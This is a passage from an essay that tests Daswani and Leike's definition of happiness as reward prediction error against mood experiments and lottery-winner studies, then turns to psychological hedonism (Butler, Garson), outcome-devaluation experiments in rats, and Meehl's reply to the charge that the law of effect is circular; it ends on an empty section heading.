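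The pattern held in a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players, but the game is a weak test of whether expectations matter. Expected rewards were close to zero, so reward and prediction error were nearly the same. When Daswani and Leike tried their own definition on the phone data, their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' model and 0.59 for a model in which happiness is just recent reward. Daswani and Leike call their analysis inconclusive. The laboratory experiment with hidden outcomes is much better evidence that expectations matter, even though it had only 21 participants.

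An independent team repeated the behavioural experiment with a plan registered in advance. They report in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021) that they mostly confirmed the original results.

A more serious revision came from one of the original researchers. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. The screen showed each car's prize, which changed at random, but participants had to learn from experience which car tended to win. If someone gives a car an 80% chance of winning and it wins, the surprise about winning is 0.2 whatever the prize, whereas the surprise about reward grows with the prize. Happiness followed the surprise about winning. The size of the prize influenced which car people chose, but it did not help to explain how they felt afterwards.

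This counts against Daswani and Leike's definition as it stands, because δ should grow with the prize. A defender could say that momentary happiness responds to what a person currently has to learn, which was nothing in the 2014 experiment and only the odds in the races. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it makes happiness a different quantity from the error in expected reward.

*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large study, with 2,043 participants, of whom 1,142 did the gambling task. In every group that gambled, prediction error again had more weight than expected value. People with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors. People with more anxiety-specific symptoms reacted more, but this result was weak and appeared consistently only when the researchers pooled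 their non-clinical samples. Mood also drifted over the session regardless of how the gambles went.

These models all include a personal baseline, which the definition lacks. If two people with baselines of 60 and 30 both get exactly what they expected, they still report happiness of about 60 and 30. Daswani and Leike concede that they can't explain such differences and suggest that biology might. So the experiments support the view that prediction errors raise and lower people's happiness, which is a much weaker claim than that happiness is prediction error.

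### Lottery winners

A gambling task lasts less than an hour, so researchers have studied lottery winners to find out whether people adapt to a permanent improvement, as the woman with the pay rise does. In 1978, Brickman and colleagues compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and found no significant difference in happiness. Daswani and Leike cite the study as support for their definition, under which happiness should return to zero once people have learned to predict their new rewards.

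Twenty-two lottery winners are too few to show that. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the earlier study's result to an effect of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize in the earlier study was about $1.18 million in 2011 dollars. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, that study is compatible with winners being anywhere from about 0.4 standard deviations less happy than their neighbours to about 0.7 happier, which would be a large difference.

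Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared only players whose winnings differed by chance, such as people who won different amounts under the same prize plan in the same year. Earlier research on these lotteries had found that winners spend the money slowly, so many of them were still richer when surveyed.

| Measure | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | Standard error |
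|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The effect on life satisfaction is small, about 0.07 of a point on a 0-to-10 scale, but real, and it did not fade over the period. The effects on happiness and mental health are smaller and may be zero. Several earlier studies had reported large benefits for mental health, but Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that those studies included too few large prizes to measure an effect of any plausible size.

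So the answer depends on what "happiness" means. The mental health questions ask how often people have had good and bad feelings in the past two weeks, and the results fit the prediction that feelings return to normal. They don't confirm it, because nobody surveyed these winners in the first weeks to see whether their mood had risen at all. But life satisfaction did not return to normal. It behaves less like δ than like V, which rises from 100 to 120 in the pay-rise example and stays there. That makes sense, because someone rating her life as a whole is judging how things are going, not whether they have just improved.

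A defender could still try to explain life satisfaction with δ. Rutledge and colleagues mention the possibility that life satisfaction reflects momentary happiness added up over a long time, and in the example that sum stays at 18 after the rise. But on this view, a woman who had always earned 12 would be less satisfied than one whose pay had risen from 10 to 12. Lottery studies can't test this, because they compare winners with similar people who won less or nothing, not with people who were rich all along.

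### The cookie

Brian Tomasik, who has written about whether artificial reinforcement learners matter morally, objects that the definition puts happiness at the wrong moment. He asks whether you would rather have just learned, unexpectedly, that you will get a cookie in a few minutes, or be eating the cookie after hearing that news. Suppose the cookie is worth 10 and arrives one step after the news. With γ = 0.9, the news gives δ = 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, and eating the cookie gives δ = 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The learning signal moves to the cue, as it did in the monkeys expecting juice, but Tomasik thinks the main pleasure is in eating the cookie, and so comes from r.

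Daswani and Leike can agree with nearly all of this. They equate pleasure with reward and distinguish it from happiness, so on their account the eater has pleasure without a change in happiness. Tomasik accepts that their definition captures something, which he describes as "being pleased of one's current state in a high-level sense", but he disputes whether it matters as much morally as pleasure and pain.

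A defender could also object that the test doesn't show when people are happier, since they may choose the moment of eating because they want the cookie. Waiting can be enjoyable too. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* presents a model in which a prediction error increases the value of looking forward to a reward. This would help explain why surprising good news feels so good, but it also means that part of the pleasure of waiting lasts longer than the error that caused it.

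Pain is a harder case for the defender. Suppose a patient has had the same severe pain for years, with a reward of −10 a day, and has no hope that it will change. She values her future at −100, so δ = −10 − 90 + 100 = 0. The definition implies that she is not unhappy. Daswani and Leike can reply that she has plenty of displeasure, which they count separately. But they want a theory of happiness partly to derive ethical standards for the treatment of algorithms, and a standard based only on δ would permit any amount of pain that the algorithm had learned to expect.

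## Feedback as the origin of goals, not their object

Daswani and Leike concluded that an agent pursuing its own happiness has stopped being a reinforcement learner. The English clergyman Joseph Butler gave a similar warning about people in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), arguing that someone who attends too closely to his own interest will miss many pleasures within his reach. He thought happiness comes from getting the things we want, such as food, honour or the good of a neighbour, so someone who wanted only to be happy would have no source of happiness.

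Butler argued against the content claim. He distinguished "self-love", the general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections", which are desires for particular things. He pointed out that eating gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone only because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. Since the pleasure depends on the appetite, he concluded that the appetite is for the food itself, not the pleasure.

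Elliott Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, explains the difference by separating pleasure from the expectation of pleasure. Suppose a friend tells a man that fly-fishing is delightful. He wants that pleasure, so he comes to want to catch a trout. He catches one and is thrilled, but he wouldn't have been if he hadn't wanted to catch it. Butler's premise is true of this man, since his pleasure depended on his desire. But the desire came from an expectation of pleasure, as a hedonist would predict.

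The Scottish jurist Lord Kames tried to repair the argument in 1751 by claiming that nobody can expect to enjoy a kind act until they want to do it, because without the desire there would be nothing to enjoy. Tilley answers that people can expect pleasure for many other reasons. They may have enjoyed similar things before, or someone they trust may have told them they would enjoy it, as the fisherman's friend did before the fisherman had any interest in trout.

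A more stubborn hedonist could say that the man never wanted a trout, only the pleasure he connected with catching one. Tilley thinks Butler's argument cannot refute this without begging the question, although he finds it hard to name anyone who has clearly defended the view in print. Butler did answer a similar claim, that every desire counts as self-love because it is the man's own. He replied that every action would then come from self-love by definition, and we would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his advantage from one who ruins himself to take revenge. The LessWrong commenter's broader definition of happiness has the same problem.

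Butler's premise still undermines a common reason for accepting hedonism. People usually feel pleasure when they get what they wanted. If Butler is right, much of this pattern occurs because getting something is pleasant when you wanted it, whatever led you to want it. This is simpler than the hedonist explanation that people wanted the pleasure all along, which Tilley points out would work only if people were also good at predicting what will please them. Butler's premise isn't true of every pleasure, since a cool breeze can please someone who wasn't hoping for one, and Marge enjoyed her first frog legs without wanting them. But it only has to be true of many pleasures to weaken the case for hedonism.

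### Two ways for pleasure to govern people

Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure govern what people do. Garson (2016) argues in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* that this could mean two things, and that philosophers have usually considered only one.

According to inferential hedonism, people ultimately want only their own pleasure (which here includes avoiding pain). They want other things because they believe those things will bring pleasure, so each of these other desires results from an inference. This is the content claim, with pleasure as the feedback.

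According to reinforcement hedonism, people's ultimate desires can be about anything, including the welfare of others, but an ultimate desire lasts only if it is linked to pleasure, whether or not the person believes that it is. This is a narrower version of the origin claim. It requires pleasure and not just any feedback, and it concerns what keeps a desire going, so it allows that some desires are innate. Garson compares the process to natural selection. Among a person's ultimate desires, those that bring pleasure persist and the others die out. The AI researcher Alex Turner has made a parallel claim about AI systems trained on reward.

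If reinforcement hedonism is true, Butler and Bentham can both be right. A mother can want her son to recover for his own sake, as Butler would say, while pleasure and pain determine whether she keeps wanting it.

Some desires last for decades without ever being satisfied, which looks like a problem for Garson. A monk may want sex all his life and never have it, and a woman may hope for world peace and never see it. Garson replies that they get pleasure from imagining what they want, and that this is enough to sustain their desires. He thinks a desire for revenge can work the same way. A man can enjoy picturing his revenge while knowing he probably wouldn't enjoy taking it.

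This reply is more convincing for the monk than for the woman. Thinking about world peace tends to remind people of wars, and the monk's daydreams may also torment him. Garson does not say how to weigh the pleasure of imagining something against the pain of going without it. Until he does, almost any lasting desire will fit his theory. A second difficulty comes from Butler. If the monk enjoys thinking about sex because he wants it, he would feel that pleasure whether or not it helped sustain the desire. Garson's opponents should therefore predict pleasant daydreams, just as he does.

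The chess player also needs a source of pleasure like this, now that nobody praises her. Garson could say that she enjoys her games, or enjoys imagining them. But if imagining a game pleases her only because it makes her expect a good one, then the imagining is like the black square in Pavlov's laboratory, which could not keep its value once the metronome lost its own. A daydream can sustain a desire for a lifetime only if it is rewarding in itself.

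Garson says his view would be refuted if one brain process, such as the release of dopamine, caused both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, but the pleasure itself did nothing to strengthen them. In 2016 he thought the evidence left this possibility open. Such a finding would not refute the general claim that goals originate in feedback, because some other kind of feedback could still strengthen desires.

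Garson also concedes that he cannot rule out other ways of sustaining a desire. A man who helps the homeless will plausibly lose the desire to help if helping always ends in misery, but it is much harder to show that nothing except pleasure could keep the desire alive. Garson leaves that question to future research, so his claim that only pleasure sustains desires is a conjecture.

### Do learned motives break free of their source?

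In *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964), the philosopher Michael Slote used a similar picture of learning to argue for egoism. He drew on learning theorists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, who assumed a small number of unlearned drives, including hunger, thirst, sleep and sex, and explained all other motives as products of these drives and the laws of reinforcement. They also denied that learned motives become independent of whatever first produced them, an independence the psychologist Gordon Allport called "functional autonomy". Slote called the basic drives "selfish" and argued that, if these theorists were right, egoism might have an empirical basis.

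On this kind of account, a baby comes to value her mother's smile because it comes with milk. As a child she learns to share her toys because sharing earns the smile, and as an adult she gives to charity because giving feels like sharing. Without functional autonomy, all of these values still depend on the milk or on something equally basic. If the basic rewards stopped, she would stop valuing the smile and eventually stop being generous.

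Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that she gives to charity for the sake of milk, or for her own sake. Slote infers what a motive is for from what it depends on, and Garson's distinction shows why that inference fails. A nurse might resign if the hospital stopped paying her, yet still want her patients to recover for their own sake while she works there. Slote would be right that such concern is conditional, and people may reasonably value it less than concern that would survive any loss, but it is still concern for another person.

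Butler would also have objected to calling hunger selfish. A hungry man wants bread, which is no more a part of himself than his neighbour's welfare is. Butler therefore held that hunger, ambition, revenge and benevolence are all equally interested or disinterested. If he is right, even the first motive in the chain isn't selfish.

Allport's claim seems to describe the chess player well, since she first played for praise and now plays for the game. But someone who denies functional autonomy can always suppose that an unnoticed reward, such as the thrill of a neat combination, keeps her playing. The fact that she has carried on for thirty years therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

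The theories do make different predictions about two unusual events. In one, a persuasive book convinces her that she no longer enjoys chess, although she still does. In the other, she stops getting any pleasure from playing chess or imagining a game, but she doesn't notice and still believes she enjoys it.

| Theory | She wrongly believes the pleasure has gone | The pleasure has gone, but she doesn't notice |
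|---|---|---|
| Inferential hedonism | She stops wanting to play | She still wants to play |
| Reinforcement hedonism | She still wants to play | Her desire fades |
| Functional autonomy | She still wants to play | She still wants to play |

These predictions are about wanting to play for the sake of the game or its pleasure. She might play for money in any of the six cases. It is difficult to separate what people feel from what they believe they feel, so a clean experiment is unlikely soon.

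### The argument from parental care

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried to settle the content claim by asking what evolution would have built. Their argument appeared in *Unto Others* (1998), and Garson sets out the part that concerns parents roughly as follows:

1. Parents typically care for their children, and natural selection brought this about.
2. Selection could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Or it could have given them an ultimate desire only for their own pleasure, and made looking after children pleasant.
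3. Both designs were about equally available to our ancestors, because both use the same machinery of beliefs and desires.
4. Both designs use about the same amount of energy. It takes no more calories to want you to eat ice cream than to want to eat it myself.
5. A parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare is more reliable, because the pleasure-seeking parent will stop helping if she stops believing that it will please her.
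6. So selection more probably produced parents who want their children's welfare for its own sake.

Selection might also have produced parents with both designs. Inferential hedonism would still be false, because those parents would have an ultimate desire for someone else's welfare.

Made-up numbers can illustrate step 5. Suppose both kinds of parent notice a child in danger 99% of the time. The altruistic parent then helps in 99% of emergencies. The pleasure-seeking parent helps only if she also believes that helping will make her feel better. If she believes this 99% of the time, she helps in about 98% of emergencies. This difference of one percentage point is small, but it could matter a great deal over thousands of generations.

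The philosopher Stephen Stich objects that natural selection doesn't always produce the better design. Garson accepts this, but replies that Sober and Wilson offer their argument as one piece of evidence, not as a proof. Stich's more serious criticism, of step 5, is that a parent's belief that looking after her child will please her might be so deeply entrenched that no evidence could dislodge it. In the example, she would then hold the belief 100% of the time, and both parents would help in 99% of emergencies.

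Garson answers that the pleasure-seeking design still has more parts. It needs a desire for pleasure, the entrenched belief, and the desire to help that results from them, whereas the altruistic design needs only the desire to help. A mutation could prevent the belief from developing, so the pleasure-seeking parent should be at least slightly less reliable.

Counting parts is not very convincing. If inferential hedonism is true, animals need a desire for pleasure anyway, because it also gets them to eat and mate. Only the entrenched belief exists specifically for the sake of children. The altruistic design also has one such part, the desire for the child's welfare, and a mutation could prevent that from developing too. We can't say which part would fail more often without knowing how easily genes can build each one. Sober and Wilson's argument does show that we have no reason to treat hedonism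 as the default view of human motives, which was one of their aims, but it is weak evidence that hedonism is false.

A similar argument could be made against reinforcement hedonism. If a father's concern for his baby lasts only as long as it brings him pleasure, a month of broken nights should put it at risk. Garson replies that the two kinds of parent in Sober and Wilson's argument differ only in what they want, so it is reasonable to assume that they use about the same energy. Reinforcement hedonism and its rivals, however, involve different machinery for sustaining desires, and nobody knows how much energy each kind uses. That is a fair reply to step 4, but it doesn't remove the worry about reliability. Garson would have to say that the baby's smiles outweigh the broken nights, or that the father gets enough pleasure from picturing his child safe and well.

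### Rats that had to taste the sugar again

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or only because reward has strengthened the action. They train the animal to work for a food, make the food less attractive, and then watch whether the animal still works for it. They give no food during the test, so the animal can't learn there that the action now leads to the less attractive food.

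*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment with illness, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When both groups later had access to the lever but got no pellets, the rats that had come to associate pellets with illness pressed less.

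The lever had never made any rat ill. To press less, the rats had to combine their knowledge that the lever produced pellets with what they had since learned about pellets. So these rats were pressing *for* pellets. Past reward had also strengthened their pressing, but that alone would have left both groups pressing equally.

*Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture notes on the philosophy of behavioural science, quotes Dickinson on a complication he discovered on holiday. He ate watermelon for the first time, then drank red wine and was ill. He woke up thirsty the next day and walked straight back to the melon stall. His appetite faded when he saw the melon, and when he managed to take a bite, he couldn't stand it. He hadn't eaten watermelon since. His body had apparently acquired the aversion overnight, but he still had the goal of eating melon until he had one in front of him.

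Balleine and Dickinson tested this on rats in 1991. They trained thirsty rats in a single session to press a lever for sugar solution. They made some of the rats ill immediately afterwards and the others ill only after a delay, too late for an aversion to form. They then gave half of each group another taste of the solution and gave the rest water. Finally, they tested how often the rats pressed the lever when it produced nothing.

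| | Tasted sugar again | Had only water |
|---|---|---|
| Ill straight after the sugar | Pressed less | No reduction |
| Ill after a delay | No reduction | No reduction |

Only the rats that had both acquired the aversion and tasted the sugar again pressed less. The rats in the top right cell also had the aversion and would have discovered it with one sip, but they kept working for sugar. Balleine and Dickinson call the missing step incentive learning, meaning that the animal has to find out from direct experience what a food is now worth to it.

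The same is true of hunger. A rat that has learned to press a lever for a food while hungry won't press less when it is full, unless it has already eaten that food while full. The LessWrong post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* gives a human example. When the author's children miss a meal, they get grumpy instead of hungry, and are amazed at their first bite by how much they want food.

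Robert Rescorla reported results in 1992 and 1994 that seemed to contradict this. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. They cut back on the action that had produced that food, although they had not tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues think the explanation is how close each action is to the food. In the 1991 experiment, the rats pressed a lever and then pushed a panel to reach the sugar. As soon as they had the aversion, they pushed the panel less but kept pressing the lever. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing or pulling was his rats' last action before reaching the food.

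To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pressing a lever and then pulling a chain or the reverse. The rats first worked for water and then had one session with sugar solution. Eight became ill immediately after it and the other eight six hours later. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had been ill immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the first just as often. When sugar was available again, they soon cut back on both. In another experiment, all the rats became ill, and half then tasted sugar again. Tasting it reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

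These experiments were small, but their results agree with those of an earlier one in which researchers fed the rats until they were full instead of making them ill. They also match Dickinson's trip to the melon stall. His walk there corresponds to the first action, which depended on the value he remembered melon having, and his loss of appetite in front of the melon corresponds to the second. At that stage an animal responds directly to signs of food, much as Pavlov's dogs did, and its bodily state can change the response without the animal tasting the food again.

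The salt experiment in the title of the LessWrong post fits this explanation. Rats had learned to dislike a cue for very salty water. When experimenters made them short of salt, they sought out the cue at once, before tasting salt in their new condition. This kind of behaviour, approaching a cue, didn't depend on re-tasting in Balleine's rats either. The two kinds of behaviour also seem to differ chemically. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine. A food cue no longer made them work harder, but going without food for 23 hours still made sugar more palatable to them.

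### The hedonic interface theory

Animals therefore seem to have two kinds of motivation that can conflict. One consists of bodily states such as hunger, thirst and disgust, together with reflexes and learned reactions to cues, and the other consists of goals and beliefs about how to reach them. This raises what *Preference vs Aversion* calls an interface problem. If a rat's goals don't depend directly on its bodily needs, it is hard to see why the two usually match.

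Dickinson and Balleine's answer is the hedonic interface theory, on which pleasure and displeasure connect the two. In the sugar experiment, the rat's memory of sugar as something good gives it a goal, so it presses the lever. The illness changes how its body will react to sugar, but not the value it remembers. When the rat next drinks some, the reaction makes it feel sick, and this feeling lowers the value it places on sugar, so it presses less from then on.

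The learning rule for the bell roughly describes this. Suppose the rat remembers sugar as worth V = 1, but the illness has changed the reward its body would now give to r = −1. Until the rat tastes the sugar again, there is no r and no error, so V stays at 1. If α is 0.5, one taste changes V by 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = −1, bringing it to 0.

A brain experiment supports the idea that the animal stores such a value. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, damaged a part of the rat's brain involved in taste and devalued a food by letting the rats eat their fill. The damage weakened the effect of devaluation, but only when the food was absent during the test. This makes sense if the rats had trouble remembering the food's value, since they wouldn't need to remember it while eating the food.

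The theory also suggests an answer to the paradox of reward, the question of how an animal turns a mere sensation into a reward. The body's needs determine whether a taste is pleasant, and its pleasantness determines how much the animal values the food as a goal. Dickinson and Balleine say that the experience must be conscious, but a rat's lever pressing can't establish that.

Garson takes the theory as support for reinforcement hedonism, because pleasure changes the rat's goals without being one of them. But he acknowledges, crediting the philosopher Chandra Sripada, that an inferential hedonist can explain the same results. The rat may have wanted pleasant tastes all along and believed that sugar had one until the second taste corrected that belief. Tasting the sugar changes both what the rat feels and what it expects to feel, so the experiment can't show which of these changes altered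 its behavior.

Garson chooses between these explanations using his independent case against inferential hedonism, which depends largely on the argument from parental care. That argument is weak, so his case for preferring reinforcement hedonism is weak too. For rats, simplicity is a better reason to prefer it. The inferential explanation requires a rat to have beliefs about its own pleasure, whereas Garson's requires only that the rat wants sugar and that sugar can please or disgust it. This reason doesn't apply to people, who clearly have beliefs about their own pleasure.

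The experiments also raise a problem for Garson. The rats that had no second taste kept their goal even though sugar would now have made them feel sick. This suggests that a goal can last until a new experience changes it, without pleasure to maintain it in the meantime. The monk's desire may have lasted because he has never had the experience that would revise it, in which case Garson doesn't need the pleasant daydreams to explain it. A rat's goal lasting from one day to the next is very different from a monk's lasting for fifty years, so this is only a suggestion. But if it is right, pleasure does less than Garson claims, because it only corrects people's goals when they have relevant experiences.

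The desire for food also differs from the desires that matter most in this debate. A woman who has lost her appetite for sugar can find out by tasting some, but someone who wants world peace, or wants her grandchildren to do well after her death, has no equivalent test. The hedonic interface theory explains how bodily needs shape some goals, though it is much less clear how it would apply to goals that nobody can sample.

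### Habits that survive devaluation

Rats don't always stop working for a food they have come to dislike. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluing the food has less effect on lever pressing after longer training. Later researchers found that rats exposed to amphetamine before training keep pressing for a devalued food after much less practice.

The usual explanation is that the rats have acquired a habit. When an animal acts towards a goal, it represents what the action will produce and how much it currently values that outcome. In a habit, reward has strengthened a connection between a situation and an action, and the outcome plays no part in causing the action. The rat sees the lever and presses it, as a woman might reach for the place where a light switch used to be after an electrician has moved it.

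Habits like this support the origin claim but not the content claim. They also limit what the origin claim can explain, because reward can strengthen an action without giving the animal a lasting goal. A history of reward therefore doesn't show that someone has learned to want something.

The chess player's father may therefore have left her with a love of chess, a Sunday routine, or some of each. If a humiliating tournament puts her off the game, but she still sets out the pieces at seven o'clock on Sunday and then wonders why she bothered, setting them out was a habit. Habit doesn't explain how she plays as well, because an unfamiliar rook ending requires her to find moves that nobody has rewarded her for making.

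## Whether defining reward by its effects is circular

If the only evidence that sugar rewards rats is that they press a lever to get it, then saying they press the lever because sugar rewards them explains nothing. Psychologists argued about this problem for decades, and anyone who defines value as positive feedback faces it too.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the principle early in the twentieth century. According to his law of effect, when an animal tries several responses in a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when the situation recurs. Suppose a hungry cat is shut in a box with fish outside. It claws at the walls, pushes its nose between the bars and eventually steps on a treadle that opens the door. Over many trials, it goes to the treadle sooner.

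Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, traces the idea to Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, who thought that pleasure strengthens successful movements. Thorndike wanted a definition that did not depend on what an animal feels. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as "one which the animal does nothing to avoid" and often acts to attain or preserve. A discomforting state is one the animal avoids and abandons.

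### "The animal does what it does because it does it"

This heading is Postman's version of how a critic might restate Thorndike's definition. He thought the restatement was probably not entirely fair, but he took the danger of circularity seriously. Experimenters usually found out whether something satisfied an animal by watching it learn, and in that case they couldn't also say that the satisfaction caused the learning.

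The restatement is unfair because Thorndike's definition and his law can be about different behaviour. The definition can be applied to what the cat does with the fish, such as staying beside it and eating it, while the law is about whether the cat learns to step on the treadle. A cat could refuse to leave a plate of fish and still never learn how to reach one, in which case the law would be false. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard defended Thorndike on these grounds in 1948. But the definition also covers what the animal does to *attain* the state, which includes stepping on the treadle. An experimenter who uses the treadle as evidence that fish is satisfying no longer has an independent test of the law.

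Thorndike's work with people shows how easily defining reward by its effects becomes circular. In most of his experiments on punishment, he said "Wrong" after a mistaken answer, sometimes adding a small fine or an electric shock. He concluded that punishment does not directly weaken a response. He and his associates then found that people repeated an answer more often after a meaningless click than after "Wrong", which suggests that "Wrong" had weakened it after all. They replied that people were free to interpret the click as a reward. Postman says that this comes dangerously close to begging the question, and he is right. Unless they had evidence besides the repeated answers that people took the click as a reward, no result could have counted against Thorndike's conclusion.

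Thorndike later attributed learning to an "O.K. reaction", an unknown response of the neurons that strengthens any connection it acts on, even a useless one. Postman objected that this reaction had no measurable properties, so a researcher could infer it only after the animal had learned. He concluded that without reference to pleasure or relief from tension, the law of effect is a truism, since it means only that what follows a response somehow influences later responses. He thought a version based on pleasure could be useful if researchers could identify satisfaction without relying on the learning it was supposed to explain.

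B. F. Skinner had dismissed the problem in two sentences. He defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to change behaviour and said that this wasn't circular, because some stimuli turn out to have that power and others don't. This defends the definition well, since someone who sorts keys by whether they open the front door has learned something about the keys. But it doesn't answer Postman, who was asking about explanation. Saying that a key is one of those that open the door doesn't explain why the door opened.

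### Meehl's Martian

Meehl gave the most thorough reply in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), which begins by separating circular definitions from circular proofs. "A reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens the responses just before it" is not a circular definition, because a psychologist can say what a stimulus, a response and an increase in strength are without mentioning reinforcement. Meehl also knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law of effect by assuming it. He added that psychologists on both sides were doing experiments to test the law, which would make little sense if it were true by definition.

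He admitted that something still seems wrong. Whatever an animal does, something changes afterwards, even if it is only the sensations from its own muscles. If the animal then does the same thing more often, it seems to follow from the definition that one of those changes was a reinforcer. Learning without reinforcement would then be ruled out by definition, without any experiment.

A psychologist could escape by defining reinforcers without mentioning learning. Meehl considered three ways to do this and rejected them all:

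- **Pleasure.** People have motives that they are unaware of or can't put into words, and nobody can ask a rat what it enjoys.
- **Physical properties.** It seemed very unlikely that everything rewarding would have some physical property in common. Anyone looking for one would also have to know already which things were rewarding.
- **Reduction of a bodily need.** The psychologist Clark Hull favoured this definition, but physiologists could not yet say exactly what hunger was, let alone which need a rat satisfies by turning off a light.

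The objection about bodily needs reflected what was known about physiology in 1950. Schroeder can use later discoveries about dopamine to define reward physiologically, which Meehl could not have done. But Meehl thought psychologists could manage without a physiological definition.

He imagines a Martian who reasons well from evidence but has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat run repeatedly through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it turns right almost every time. The Martian lists what happens when the rat turns right. The rat gets closer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a dynamo on the other side of the campus, twists its body to the right, enters a knotted wooden box, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

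The Martian then changes these things one at a time with other rats. He repaints the wall, turns the maze to face another way and replaces the box, and the rats still learn to go wherever the seeds are. When he removes the seeds without replacing them, the rats develop no preference. He also notices that the preference often breaks down on days when the rat hardly eats the seeds, and that this depends mostly on how long ago it was last fed. So he has discovered that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in a rat that has not eaten for, say, 23 hours. He did not need the idea of pleasure to discover this, and it could have turned out to be false. Meehl calls the seeds a *situational reinforcer*.

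Next, the Martian tries the seeds on other behaviour and finds that hungry rats also learn to press levers, pull chains, roll marbles and gnaw through paper to get them. A rat can't learn to respond to a difference it can't perceive, and some sequences are too complicated for it. Other responses conflict with what the animal is strongly inclined to do. For example, it would be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat, using food, to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box. Apart from such cases, the seeds strengthen every response a rat can learn, which makes them a *trans-situational reinforcer*. Meehl counts a response as learnable if experience of any kind can strengthen it, so his definition of "learnable" doesn't presuppose reinforcement.

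If the other reinforcers the Martian tests are also trans-situational, he can generalize that all reinforcers are. Meehl calls this claim the Weak Law of Effect. The Strong Law of Effect is the claim that animals learn *only* when such a reinforcer is present.

| Statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in a hungry rat | Hungry rats find seeds on the right and don't come to turn right more often |
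| A reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens at least one response | Nothing, because this is a definition |
| Weak Law: every reinforcer strengthens every response the animal can learn | A stimulus strengthens one response but not another that the animal can learn |
| Strong Law: animals learn only with the help of such reinforcers | An animal learns something when none is present |

"The rat pulls the chain because seeds reinforced chain-pulling" now means more than "the rat pulls the chain because it does". It implies that seeds also strengthen other behaviour, and that this rat would not have learned to pull the chain if seeds or something like them had not followed. Either claim could be false. Meehl compares the explanation to attributing a patient's symptoms to the tuberculosis bacillus, which is informative even if the doctor doesn't explain how the bacillus causes them.

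### Hidden rewards and hidden forces

The Strong Law is harder to test, because its supporters can always suggest a reward that nobody noticed. Some experiments on "latent learning" seem to refute it. Rats explore a maze for days without finding food, and once food appears their errors fall sharply, as if they had been learning the layout all along. Meehl points out that the fall in errors still comes after a reward, so it doesn't contradict the law as he stated it. A supporter could also argue that the weak rewards of exploring prepared the rats to learn faster later.

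Meehl allows explanations like this if they have testable consequences. Suppose a rat turns right more and more often, and no change outside the rat explains it. A supporter of the Strong Law might say that turning right is rewarding in itself. An experimenter could test this by blocking the sensations the rat gets from turning and seeing whether it stops learning. She could also produce those sensations artificially whenever the rat lifts a paw, and see whether it lifts its paw more often. Thorndike's explanation of the click had no comparable test.

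The same standard applies to the forty-year-old chess player. If someone says that the thrill of a neat combination keeps her playing, the thrill should also be able to strengthen other behavior. For example, if a newspaper starts printing chess problems that give her the same thrill, she should buy it more often. If the thrill doesn't strengthen any other behavior, the explanation is doubtful.

Meehl's main comparison is with physics. If physicists define force as whatever accelerates a mass, then by definition there is a force wherever there is an acceleration. Yet a physicist who saw tumblers floating around the room at a séance would be astonished. If he became convinced it was no trick, he would probably conclude that forces could arise in a way he hadn't known about. He can't work out from the definition where forces occur. Oersted had to discover that a wire carrying a current exerts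 a force on a compass needle, and Ampère that two such wires attract or repel each other. Psychologists likewise had to discover what reinforces behaviour, and Meehl thought it irrational to demand a definition from which they could work this out beforehand.

This answers the charge of circularity, but the concept of force is useful only because physicists found general laws about when forces occur. If every force acted on just one object, we would learn very little from being told that a force moved it. The concept of a reinforcer is similarly useful only if the Weak Law, or some other rule, predicts what will reinforce what. Meehl said the Weak Law could have exceptions without much harm, as long as psychologists could say what they were.

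### Children who ate chocolate in order to play pinball

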